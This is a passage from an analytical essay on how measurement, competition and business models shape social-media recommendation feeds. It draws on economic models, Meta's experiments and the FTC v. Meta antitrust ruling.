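| 14 | −0.45% |
| 30 | 0 |
| 90 | +0.75% |
| 365 | +1.00% |

A company that tested the change for two weeks would see a loss and probably abandon it. If it had waited, daily use would have been back to normal after 30 days, and the company would have made up all the lost time by about day 69.

Short tests also overrepresent frequent users, because people who visit once a month may not appear in a one-week test. Occasional visitors are probably closer to leaving, and the participation constraint depends on them, so a platform can underestimate how many people a bad ranking drives away.

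Short tests can also understate the effects of advertising. The music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements its listeners heard and found that the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. A company that relied on the two-month figure might run more advertisements than is best for its own profits.

It is hard to know how common such mistakes are. The experts thought published examples exaggerate the problem, because a reversal makes a better story than a test with no surprises. But companies tend to stop experiments that start badly, so they rarely find out which would have recovered. Both points seem right, and there is little public data to show which matters more.

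### How far would better measurement go?

If short tests lead platforms to rank badly, some of the apparent conflict between platforms and users is a measurement problem, and a company could profit from fixing it. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) argues that executives care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a lot of engagement for more daily users.

But a platform can maximize long-run retention without doing what is best for its users. In the potato-chip model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that measured long-run watch time perfectly would still make its videos so hard to stop watching that a visit was worth almost nothing to the user. Better measurement keeps the platform from driving users away, but gives it little reason to do more for them.

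Real platforms have more reason to improve, since some users are always close to leaving. Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023) reports that users in Facebook's notification test were more satisfied and also used Facebook more after a year. Instagram's results are similar but less striking. Meta (2022) reported that sending substantially fewer notifications caused no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes another reduction that raised engagement rates, but a rate can rise just because the company stops sending notifications that people ignore.

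Surveys can also help a platform predict who will return. *Retentive Relevance* describes a survey that asks users whether they intend to come back for more of what they have seen. Their answers predicted next-day returns better than engagement did, especially for people with little history on the platform, and a social network used the measure to adjust its live ranking. But the next day is a short horizon, and a question about coming back measures loyalty more directly than it measures benefit to the user.

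Companies could make more use of signals other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven platforms. The participants concluded that these signals could improve results for both platforms and society, and they blamed slow adoption largely on technical barriers, such as too little high-quality data. That explanation is plausible, but most of the platforms' representatives had worked on these systems themselves, which may make them more inclined to blame the data than the business model.

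### Time is not revenue

People spent less time on Facebook after it started showing fewer viral videos in late 2017. Facebook (2018) said that its changes had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day, about 5% of the total, or around two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* notes that the drop came before the company announced its better-known changes to the News Feed in January 2018.

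Revenue in the same quarter was 47% higher than a year earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Facebook reports $15.9bn profit after ‘hard’ year*. An analyst told Reuters that revenue per advertisement had risen a lot. A 5.3% rise in the average price of advertisements makes up for a 5% fall in their number, so a platform can maintain its revenue even if users spend less time on it.

This doesn't prove that the change did no harm to Facebook's business. The company was growing quickly, and outsiders have no comparison group to show whether revenue would have risen faster without the change. The number of daily users in the United States and Canada also fell for the first time that quarter, although the change in ranking may not have been the cause. Facebook was under heavy public pressure over what it was showing people, so it may have made the change as much to protect its reputation as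 to serve its users.

None of the academic experiments measured revenue. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge moved ordinary posts but left advertisements in place, so it can't show whether advertisers would pay more to appear in a calmer feed, or whether people click on fewer advertisements when they are less agitated.

### When everybody's feed changes

During these experiments, creators kept writing for the old rankings. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce hostility more if a platform used them for everyone and creators adapted. Use of the platform would probably fall less too, because the software would have more good posts to choose from, but some successful creators might take their audiences elsewhere. Milli and colleagues warn that the wider effects of ranking by stated preference are hard to predict.

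The loss also depends on what else people can do with their time. Participants in these studies could close a feed they found dull and open TikTok, which hadn't changed. If every platform made the same change, users would have fewer places to find what they missed, and each platform would probably lose less than if it acted alone.

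## When does competition make recommendations serve users better?

The standard argument for competition is that if two platforms are otherwise the same, users will move to the one with slightly better recommendations. The other then has to improve its own to win them back, and this continues until neither can gain by skewing its recommendations in its own favour. Petrol stations across the road from each other hold down prices in much the same way.

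The argument that competition makes recommendations serve users better works when users can tell which platform's recommendations are better and the platforms are nearly interchangeable. When the platforms differ, adding a rival can improve rankings for users, worsen them or leave them unchanged.

### Adding a second platform

The search diversion model of Hagiu and Jullien places people at different points on a line, with the platform at one end. In the two-platform version, a rival opens at the other end and each person uses only one platform. The cost of distance, *t*, now measures how different the platforms seem to users. If *t* is low, a slightly better list attracts many people from the other platform.

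As before, *u* is the value of the content, an advertisement earns *r* times as much as content, *s* is the chance of diversion and *V*(*s*) is the value of a visit. If everyone visits one platform or the other, platform A's share of users is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{V(s_A) - V(s_B)}{2t}$$

Each platform chooses the *s* that maximises its share multiplied by its revenue per visitor, taking the other's choice as given. When both settle on the same *s*, the solution for evenly spread attention costs is

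$$s = \frac{r-1-k}{kr-r+1}, \qquad k = \frac{u^2}{2t}$$

With *r* = 4 this becomes (3 − *k*)/(4*k* − 3). Since *s* is a probability, it stays at 0 when *k* is above 3 and at 1 when *k* is between 1 and 1.2. When *k* is below 1, the person midway between the platforms would use neither if *s* were 1, so the platforms lower *s* to 2*k* − 1, just enough to keep that person. When *k* is below 0.75, the platforms no longer compete for anyone, and each behaves like a monopolist.

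The table uses the same invented numbers as before (*u* = 0.6 and *r* = 4) and varies only *t*. The last two columns give the average person's benefit minus the cost of distance, counting those who stay at home as zero.

| Difference *t* | *k* | Diversion, one platform | Diversion, two platforms | Benefit, one platform | Benefit, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.165 |
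| 0.10 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.050 | 0.115 |
| 0.12 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.048 | 0.053 |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

When *t* is 0.10, the standard argument holds. If both platforms copied the monopolist and set *s* to 0.8, each would have half the users and earn 0.70. A platform that cut *s* to 0.5 would attract 60% of users. Its revenue per visitor would fall from 1.40 to 1.20, but its profit would rise to 0.72. The other platform would respond by cutting *s* too, and both would end up with *s* at 0.29.

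### Why a rival can make the list worse

When *t* is 0.15, adding a second platform doubles diversion from 0.5 to 1. Suppose a platform raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.71, which increases its revenue per visitor by 12.5%. A monopolist's share of the population would fall from 80% to 70%, a loss of 12.5% of its visitors, so its profit would fall slightly. If the platform had one competitor, its share would fall from 50% to 45%, a loss of only 10% of its visitors, so its profit would rise. The other platform would then do best by raising its own *s* to 0.85, and the two would keep raising *s* in response to each other until both showed every visitor the advertisement first.

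A given change in the list moves half as many people when the platform has a rival. Anyone slightly closer to one platform is also slightly further from the other, so the boundary between them shifts only half as far. An improvement that would win a monopolist 10% of the population would therefore win a competing platform 5%. Hagiu and Jullien explain that users are harder to attract under competition, so platforms may prefer to earn more from each one.

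This doesn't happen at low *t*, where a monopolist can divert people a little more without losing any of them, which a platform with a rival can never do. In the published version of their paper, Hagiu and Jullien summarise the result as less diversion under intense competition and more under mild competition.

Users can be better off overall even with more diversion. In the table, the average person always gains from the second platform, even when *t* is 0.15, because many people now have a platform closer to their tastes. But at that value, the 60% of people nearest the original platform lose, because their list gets worse and the new platform is of little or no use to them.

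Adding a rival also differs from making two existing rivals more alike. If two competing platforms become more alike, so that *t* falls from 0.15 to 0.06, diversion falls steadily from 1 to 0. We can therefore be more confident that rankings will improve when a measure makes it easier to swap one platform for another than when a very different platform enters the market.

### Competing with money instead of the list

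Hagiu and Jullien prove, however, that competition does not affect diversion when platforms can charge users for access or pay them to visit. Each platform chooses the same diversion as a monopolist that can charge, no matter how similar the platforms are, and uses the fee to compete.

In the example with *t* at 0.10, *s* = 1 with or without a rival. A monopolist pays each visitor 0.01, while two competing platforms each pay 1.40 of the 1.50 that a visitor brings in. Competition makes users far better off, but the list is as bad as under monopoly. Without payments, competition would reduce *s* to 0.29, a much better list. With or without a rival, platforms would stop diverting people if an advertisement earned less than about 1.3 times as much as content.

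Few feeds pay their users, and one that did would presumably attract many fake accounts. But a platform could compete by offering points or free extras without changing its ranking. As with a monopolist, being able to charge users reduces diversion only if the resulting fee is positive.

Competition over advertisers alone doesn't help users either. Hagiu and Jullien consider two platforms that everyone can use at no extra cost, and a single advertiser that will sign with only one of them. Each platform still diverts users as much as a monopoly would, because that creates the most profit to share with the advertiser, and competition only increases the advertiser's share.

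### Biases that cancel

Hagiu and Jullien's two platforms have the same incentive to favor themselves over users, since both earn more from advertisements. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies providers whose incentives differ from one another. The paper is about AI models that advise people, but its reasoning applies to other recommendation services.

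Each provider commits to a way of answering. In the version closest to choosing a platform, the user then tries them all and picks the one that serves the user best. Providers care about what the user finally does, even if the user took someone else's advice. Write *u* for the user's payoff and *U*ᵢ for provider *i*'s, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The central assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, plus a constant *c*, stays within ε of the user's:

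$$\Bigl|\sum_i w_i U_i + c - u\Bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

This must hold for every action and circumstance, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Collina and colleagues prove that the user then gets at least what a perfectly aligned provider would offer, minus 2ε, in every equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no provider could gain by changing only its own policy.

They give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A suits half of patients and drug B suits the other half. The right drug is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Each sponsor cares about patients but also values a sale of its own drug at 15. (These numbers are invented, and the payoffs below are averages per patient.)

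| Advice the doctor follows | Patient | A's model | B's model | Average of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5 | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Always B | 5 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Whichever drug suits | 10 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

If A's model were the only one, it would always recommend A. With both models on the market, B's sponsor gets only 5 when the doctor follows A's model, but it could win the doctor over with honest advice and get 17.5. B's model could start out only slightly more accurate than A's, but A's sponsor would respond, and both models would end up honest. The two brand biases cancel because the average in the last column is always 7.5 above the patient's payoff.

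The general proof works the same way. If the user were doing badly, any provider could switch to honest advice and win the user. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each does at least as well as it would if the user got honest advice. The weighted average of the providers' payoffs must therefore also be at least as high as under honest advice. That average closely follows the user's own payoff, so the user can't be much worse off than with honest advice.

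If the maker of drug A sponsors both models, each gets 20 when the doctor always prescribes A and 17.5 when the advice is honest. Neither has a reason to be honest, and the patient gets 5. Adding a third model with the same sponsor would change nothing, because no weighting can cancel a bias that all the providers share.

This pessimistic result depends on the sponsor gaining from every sale of A, whichever model recommended it. A shop or booking site usually earns only from its own customers. Suppose two sites' only incentive is a commission of 15 on each sale of A they make. If both always recommend A and split the customers equally, each earns 7.5 per customer in the market. If one becomes slightly more accurate, it wins all the customers and earns nearly 15. So competition can reduce even a shared bias if users switch readily, as in Hagiu and Jullien's model when *t* is low.

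For competition to serve users better, the providers also have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer about a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. A correct verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one is worth 1. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor calls everyone guilty and the defence lawyer admits guilt in only half of the guilty cases. A judge who carefully combines their statements then gets 1.67 on average, even though the lawyers' interests add up exactly to the judge's. If the lawyers respond to each other, the judge learns the truth and gets 2. By the same reasoning, a user who compares two biased lists may still be badly informed if the platforms ignore the comparison.

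### Do real biases cancel?

Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable weighted averages exist. For films, they used people's average ratings in the MovieLens dataset as the user's preferences. They created 100 "providers" by giving a language model 100 differently worded instructions to rate films as a typical viewer would. The best weighted average had about 71% less squared error than the best single provider. The reduction was about 52% on 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, although a language model also supplied the user's preferences in that test. Typical error fell by about 46% and 31%, respectively.

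A simple average did worse on films than the best single provider, so the weights matter. The theorem requires that the right weights exist, but not that anyone knows them.

In another test, Collina and colleagues compared nine language models with individual respondents from OpinionQA, a set of answers to American opinion surveys. They present results for four surveys, with 50 randomly chosen respondents in each. In all four, the best mixture of models matched people more closely than the best single model. Adding models generally improved the match.

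These results are encouraging but indirect. The 100 providers were versions of one model and had no commercial interests. The tests also measured average error, whereas the theorem requires a limit on the worst-case error. A mixture with a small error on most questions could still have a large error on the question where providers have the most money at stake.

In simulations of small games with up to six providers, the user did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, even in the worst equilibrium, and usually did better. In most cases, adding a second provider made the user significantly better off. But the simulated user knew exactly how good each provider was, so the simulations test the mathematics more than they test how real markets behave.

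Collina and colleagues suggest that biases might also cancel by accident. If every provider tries to serve the user but misses in a random direction, the average of many providers will be close to the target. This could take a lot of providers. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible circumstances, their formula requires 415 of them for a 95% chance that a simple average is within 0.1 of the user's payoff everywhere. (Better weights might require fewer.)

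The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but language models' errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If three models are equally inaccurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces squared error by about 15%, instead of the 67% it would if the errors were independent.

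Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that most pairs of models also lean the same way on matters of opinion. None of these studies measured commercial bias, which could differ more between companies. But they are fairly strong evidence against relying on models' accidental errors to cancel out.

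### One ranking for everyone, or one for each user

Users also differ from each other. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users and examines whether it matters if providers can treat each one differently.

Competition can fail to help users when each provider must give everyone the same information. Suppose two users want to know the same fact, and each can also choose a safe option without knowing it. Provider 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 gets the answer right and 2/3 if user 2 chooses the safe option. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped. Each provider then gains 1/3 by telling both users the fact and 2/3 by telling neither, so both withhold it and neither user can do better by switching.

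With personalised answers, provider 1 can tell user 1 and provider 2 can tell user 2, so both users learn the fact. Collina and colleagues prove that when a version of the cancelling condition holds for each user separately, every user gets nearly what an aligned provider would offer. The guarantee covers only what all the providers know, so a platform with far more data than its rivals may have no reason to use the extra data to benefit its users.

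Personalisation also protects existing users when a new user joins. In one of the paper's examples without personalisation, a user gets a payoff of 1 from a provider that reveals everything. When a second user joins whom the provider would rather keep uninformed, the provider stops revealing anything, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3.

A shared policy can still work if each provider's goal is a positive mixture of the users' goals, but this condition is harder to meet. In a test on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the error was 30 to 40% larger than for the weaker condition. The guarantee also multiplies this error by a factor that reflects how little weight providers give to the worst-served group. With a single model, the factor ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000. Even at 7, the guarantee is uninformative unless the error is below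 about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two models greatly reduced the factor.

A monopolist uses personalisation to divert people who are unlikely to leave. Under competition, personalisation can help users, though not all equally. Suppose the two platforms in the earlier example could choose a separate *s* for each person. With *t* at 0.10, someone midway between them would never see the advertisement first, because either platform could win that person with a better list. Someone right next to one platform would see it first on every visit, because the other platform is too distant to attract them. The average visit would be worth 0.13, slightly less than the 0.14 when each platform uses one *s* for everybody. With *t* at 0.15, personalisation would raise the average from 0.09 to 0.12.

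### Feeds that live on advertising

The argument that competing biases cancel out applies poorly to feeds financed by advertising, because they all gain when people stay longer and see more advertisements. Some of their other biases differ. For example, one owner may favour the left and another the right, and each company may promote its own products. Competition could offset those biases without changing the feeds' shared interest in showing more advertisements.

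Competition for users depends on how closely the feeds substitute for one another. A US court examined this in the FTC's case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In his *Memorandum Opinion* of November 2025, Judge James Boasberg concluded that the distinction between social networking and social media apps had broken down. According to A&O Shearman's *Meta “Holds No Monopoly” And Defeats FTC Antitrust Lawsuit*, the court asked whether a company that controlled both Facebook and Instagram could profitably make them slightly worse, for example by showing more advertisements. It placed TikTok and YouTube in the same market because people shifted substantial time between the apps in a randomised payment experiment and during outages.

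In Hagiu and Jullien's terms, this suggests that *t* isn't high enough to make each feed a monopoly, but it doesn't show whether *t* is low enough for competition to reduce diversion. According to Steptoe's *musings on meta*, the court also found that the four platforms now have "nearly identical" features. That makes them easier to switch between, but it also suggests that they have similar biases.

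If feeds earn nothing from ordinary posts, they have to be especially close substitutes for competition to reduce diversion much. In Hagiu and Jullien's model, this is the case where *r* is infinite. A monopolist then always sets *s* to 1, and two competing platforms set it to 1/(*k* − 1) once *k* is above 2. When *t* is 0.06, competition removed all diversion in the table, but here it only lowers *s* to 0.5. For *s* to fall to 0.1, *t* would have to fall to about 0.016.

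The number of advertisements is only a rough guide to *s* on a real feed, because a user who finds an advertisement useful hasn't been diverted in the model's sense. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Antitrust Suit Over Instagram, WhatsApp Acquisitions* quotes Boasberg's view that the effect on users also depends on the advertisements' "quality and relevance". He held that the FTC hadn't shown that Meta's advertisements made the experience worse.

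Both models also assume that users know how each platform behaves and that the platform doesn't change its behavior. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption for AI models by pointing out that companies train them at great expense and then leave them fixed. The assumption is much less true of feeds; X, for example, frequently changes its ranking weights. Hagiu and Jullien note that if a platform could change *s* after people had arrived, it would always choose 1, and people would expect this. A platform would therefore profit from a credible promise about *s*, but such a promise is hard to check when the feed changes every few weeks.

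Comparing feeds also takes effort. A new account's feed is based on little information about the user, so a fair trial could take weeks, whereas the user in Collina and colleagues' model evaluates every provider without effort. Many people already have several feeds on their phones, which makes comparison easier. But both models assume that users choose one platform and abandon the rest. These people don't, and a platform can gain their time without offering a better list.

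## When does competition make recommendations worse?

When people use several feeds, each platform has a reason to draw their time away from its rivals, even in ways that make people like the platform less. Economists call it "business stealing" when a company gains users' time or purchases from rivals without increasing the total.

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model platforms that choose how addictive to be. They define a more addictive design as one that makes a platform less worth joining but makes each further minute more attractive to people who have joined. Infinite scrolling, intrusive notifications and a feed full of low-quality posts that people watch anyway could all fit this definition. So could requiring more personal data from users at sign-up, which reduces their privacy, and using it to make the feed more absorbing.

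Competition makes recommendations worse only when a change to the algorithm has opposite effects on the value of joining a platform and the value of staying on it. If a better algorithm raises both, Ichihashi and Kim find that competition gives users better recommendations, however much time they have.

The model fits people who know a feed will hook them and may refuse to install it for that reason. Like the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, they have a far-sighted self that decides what to join and a short-sighted self that decides how long to stay. The model doesn't fit people who can use an addictive app in moderation.

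### Two opposing forces

In Ichihashi and Kim's example, a user who spends time *a* on a platform with addictiveness *d* gets

$$u(a,d) = 1 - e^{-(a-d)}$$

and each unit of time costs the user 0.5, because it could have gone to something else. If time is in hours, *d* works like a handicap. The user has to spend *d* hours on the platform just to get back to zero, and after that each minute is worth less than the one before. A higher *d* leaves the user further back on this curve, where the next minute is worth more. The platform is free and earns the same from every minute.

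Suppose the user has at most *A* hours for two platforms and fills them all. The user divides the time so that the last minute is worth the same on both, which means that *a*₁ − *d*₁ equals *a*₂ − *d*₂. Platform 1 therefore gets

$$a_1 = \frac{A}{2} + \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

A platform can take users' time from its rival by becoming more addictive, which is called business stealing. With *A* at 0.6 hours and no addictiveness, each platform gets 18 minutes. If platform 1 raises its addictiveness, *d*, to 0.05, it gets 19.5 minutes and its rival gets 16.5. The rival can win the time back by doing the same. Each platform then gets 18 minutes again, but both are worse for the user.

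Competition to be joined works the other way. The user can drop either platform and spend the time on the other, so each can raise *d* only until having both is no better than having one:

$$2\left(1 - e^{-(A/2-d)}\right) - 0.5A = 1 - e^{-(A-d)} - 0.5A$$

With *A* at 0.6, this gives a *d* of about 0.07. The user's surplus, which is the value of the platforms minus the cost of the time, is then about 0.11. (If people could join only one platform, both would set *d* to 0 to be the one they chose.)

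A monopolist with one platform has no competitor to take the user's time from. When *d* is 0, its user would like to stay for about 42 minutes but has only 36. Making the platform more addictive wouldn't gain it any more time, so it sets *d* to 0 and the user's surplus is about 0.15.

The order reverses when the user has a whole hour. At a *d* of 0, the monopolist's user would leave 18 minutes unspent. The monopolist can win those minutes by raising *d* to 0.31, where the user fills the hour and gains nothing from joining. With two platforms, a user treated this badly would drop one of them. (The right-hand side of the equation changes because someone with only one platform wouldn't fill the hour.) The two rivals therefore stop at a *d* of about 0.16, which leaves the user a surplus of about 0.07.

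| Time available (hours) | *d*, one platform | *d*, two rivals | Surplus, one platform | Surplus, two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

The lines cross at about 0.81 hours. By 2 hours there is enough time for both platforms, so they no longer compete and each behaves like a monopolist.

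For other utility functions, Ichihashi and Kim prove only the two extremes of this pattern. A second platform makes users worse off when their time is so scarce that they would use all of it even if *d* were 0. It leaves them at least as well off when a monopolist would take their whole surplus. Between these extremes, a second platform can make users better or worse off.

### More apps or more owners?

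Going from one platform to two changes two things at once, because the user gets more variety as well as a choice between companies. Ichihashi and Kim separate them by also considering a single owner that runs both platforms to maximise their joint profit and lets users join both or neither. Their formulas give the following results for the same example, with a third rival added:

| Platforms and owners | *d*, 0.6 hours | Surplus | *d*, 1 hour | Surplus |
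|---|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 0 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Two, same owner | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Two, rival owners | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Three, rival owners | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

In both cases, users are better off with two platforms under one owner than with two rivals. So when the user has an hour, the improvement over a single platform comes from having a second one, and rivalry between owners reduces that improvement. If one company owned both, making either more addictive would only take minutes from the other.

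A third competing platform helps because it makes each platform easier to give up. But this assumes that the third platform offers something new. If it copied the other two, users would gain much less variety, though they could also more easily drop a platform that behaved badly.

A weak point in the case against competition is its assumption about how a monopolist breaks ties. When the user has 0.6 hours available, a monopolist earns the same from any *d* between 0 and 0.24, because the user spends all 0.6 hours in every case. Ichihashi and Kim assume that the monopolist breaks the tie in the user's favour. If it chose 0.24 instead, the user would get nothing, and a second platform would never make users worse off.

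They remove this assumption by making addictiveness costly. Suppose each of two rivals pays 5*d*², in the same units as its revenue. A small increase in *d* wins half that amount in extra time, so each platform raises *d* until the marginal cost, 10*d*, reaches 0.5, at a *d* of 0.05. Each then spends about 4% of its revenue and still gets 18 minutes. The user's surplus is 0.14, compared with 0.22 if both had kept *d* at 0. A single owner would now strictly prefer a *d* of 0, so the result doesn't depend on its goodwill.

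Ichihashi and Kim prove a more general result for this version. If addictiveness is expensive enough to build, competing platforms choose more of it than a joint owner would, even when users have unlimited time. The argument that competition does harm is therefore strongest when addictive features require substantial investment.

### Restraint, time limits and subscriptions

When addictiveness is expensive enough, platforms would earn more if they all agreed to limit it. In the example, an agreement to keep *d* at 0 would raise each platform's profit by about 4% and the user's surplus by about half. Ichihashi and Kim suggest that platforms could agree to let people hide "like" counts or stop infinite scrolling. Neither platform would do this alone, because it would lose some of the user's time to the other. Competition authorities might also be wary of rivals agreeing on product design, even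 for a good reason.

A government could instead limit how long people spend on platforms. If the user has an hour and there is one platform, a limit of about 42 minutes makes it pointless to raise *d* and increases the user's surplus from 0 to 0.15. With two rivals, no limit on total time removes all addictiveness, because they still fight over how the user divides it. The best such limit is about 32 minutes, which raises the surplus from 0.07 to 0.11. A separate limit of 30 minutes on each platform works much better. Neither can then take time from the other, so *d* falls to 0 and the surplus rises to 0.29. (This again assumes that platforms don't raise *d* when they have nothing to gain.)

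People can't achieve the same thing by setting their own limits. Platforms design for everyone, so one person's limit doesn't change *d* and only cuts time that the person would have chosen to spend. This conclusion may be too pessimistic for people who regret their screen time, because the user in the model never spends more time than their far-sighted self expected.

Subscriptions remove the motive for addictiveness, because a platform that charges a flat fee earns nothing from extra minutes, but they can leave users worse off. If a user has an hour available, two competing subscription services would each set addictiveness (*d*) to 0 and charge about 0.13, leaving the user a surplus of 0.02, compared with 0.07 under the free, more addictive platforms.

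This happens because users gain more from extra time on an addictive platform. Someone who drops one of two addictive platforms can spend that time on the other and lose little, so each has to offer more to keep the user. Subscription services face a weaker threat of being dropped and can charge for the difference. Ichihashi and Kim prove that this always happens with two or more platforms when users' time is limited but spending it has no other downside. A service with a better feed can therefore leave users worse off after paying for it.

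### TikTok and the spread of short video

TikTok is probably the best-documented case of a rival changing other companies' recommendations. It reached the United States in 2018 with a feed that chose short videos based on viewers' interests rather than who they knew. Meta responded with a close copy, Reels, which it added to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021.

Judge Boasberg's *Memorandum Opinion* of November 18, 2025, which rejected the FTC's monopoly case against Meta, reports that by January 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos. In the previous two years alone, the share of time spent on friends' content had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and more than a third on Instagram.

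TikTok was only one of six causes that Boasberg listed for the shift towards recommended video. Smartphones had spread, mobile data had become fast and cheap, and AI had become much better at picking videos. People's friend lists were out of date, and many users now preferred group chats to public posts. Meta might have made the shift without TikTok, although Meta's own documents describe Reels as a response to it.

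The FTC appealed on January 20, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). Meta filed its opposition in August (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026), and in early October the FTC was still pressing the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service expected an appeal to be difficult because appeals courts usually overturn a trial judge's factual findings only for clear error (*Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, 2025).

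### Where the time goes

Business stealing matters only if people move time between apps. The cleanest evidence that they do is an experiment by John List, an expert witness for Meta. List tracked 6,000 people's phones and paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. The paid group cut their time on the app by about two-thirds.

List then divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of people's phone time. A ratio above 1 means that people used the app as a replacement, beyond doing more of what they usually did. For people who cut back on Facebook, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. For people who cut back on Instagram, it was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat.

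Outages and bans show the same pattern:

| Event | What people did |
|---|---|
| YouTube went down for 90 minutes, 2018 | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| India banned TikTok, 2020 | After nine months, time was up over 60% on Facebook and 150% on Instagram |
| Meta's apps went down for several hours, 2021 | TikTok gained the most time, followed by YouTube |
| TikTok went offline in the US for half a day, January 2025 | Time rose 58–72% on Instagram and 10–12% on Facebook |

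List compared India with a weighted average of other countries that had followed the same trend before the TikTok ban. In India, time on Facebook didn't change and time on Instagram rose by only about 25%. The ban is especially useful evidence because it lasted, and people might respond differently to a permanent loss than to a short outage. But Instagram introduced Reels in the same year, and the ban may have made Indians unusually keen to try it, so the rise in Instagram use probably reflects both the loss of TikTok and the arrival of a replacement.

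Most of this evidence came from Meta, which wanted to show that it had strong competitors. But the FTC offered no measurements of its own, and the results all agree. They are strong evidence that these apps take users' time from one another.

The evidence is much weaker on whether time is scarce in the model's sense. List's ratios compare apps on a phone, so they don't show how much of the freed time went to sleep, work or friends. If a more absorbing feed mostly takes time from these, its effect goes beyond business stealing, and the harm to users could be larger or smaller than in the model.

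### Did Meta's apps get better?

Boasberg found that Meta's apps had "continuously improved". He pointed to the features Meta had added and the billions it spends on research, and didn't believe users would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago.

The strongest evidence for improvement is an experiment in which Meta withheld Reels from some Instagram users. Those who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. A similar experiment on Facebook had similar results.

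Meta also tried showing some Facebook users 20% more posts from friends and others 20% fewer. Neither change had much effect on how long people spent on Facebook. Users told Meta in surveys that they wanted more of these posts, but Boasberg concluded that their behaviour didn't match what they said. He also found that people saw fewer posts from friends mainly because their friends were posting less, not because Meta was hiding them.

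The FTC noted that surveys showed users becoming less satisfied with Meta's apps. Boasberg gave this little weight because the answers followed news coverage of the company. Satisfaction rose when Mark Zuckerberg promised much of his wealth to charity, for example, and differed widely between countries with identical apps. This is a good reason to distrust those surveys as a measure of the feed, but it leaves the court with little evidence it trusted about users' stated preferences.

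### Two readings of the same evidence

One interpretation, roughly Boasberg's, is that TikTok discovered that people enjoy videos from strangers more than updates from old classmates, and competition forced Meta to offer those videos too. The other is that TikTok discovered a format that is hard to stop watching, and Meta had to copy it or lose users' time to TikTok, whether or not users were better off.

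Under both readings, people would spend more time on Instagram when it has Reels, so the 50% increase can't show which is right. If time rose by almost 50% and visits by over 10%, the average visit became about a third longer. Moreish videos also lengthened visits in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where watch time rose while the value of a visit fell, but one would expect longer visits if the videos were good, too.

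When Boasberg calculated market shares, he noted that time spent overstates the importance of video apps, because watching a video takes longer than scrolling past a picture. The same caution applies to the experiments, since someone may value three seconds looking at a friend's holiday photo more than a minute of Reels.

The drop in quitting is better evidence for the first reading. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a more addictive design makes people less willing to have the app at all. Reels had the opposite effect, which suggests it made Instagram more valuable to at least some users. But the experiment covered existing Instagram users, and a strong habit could also make them less likely to quit.

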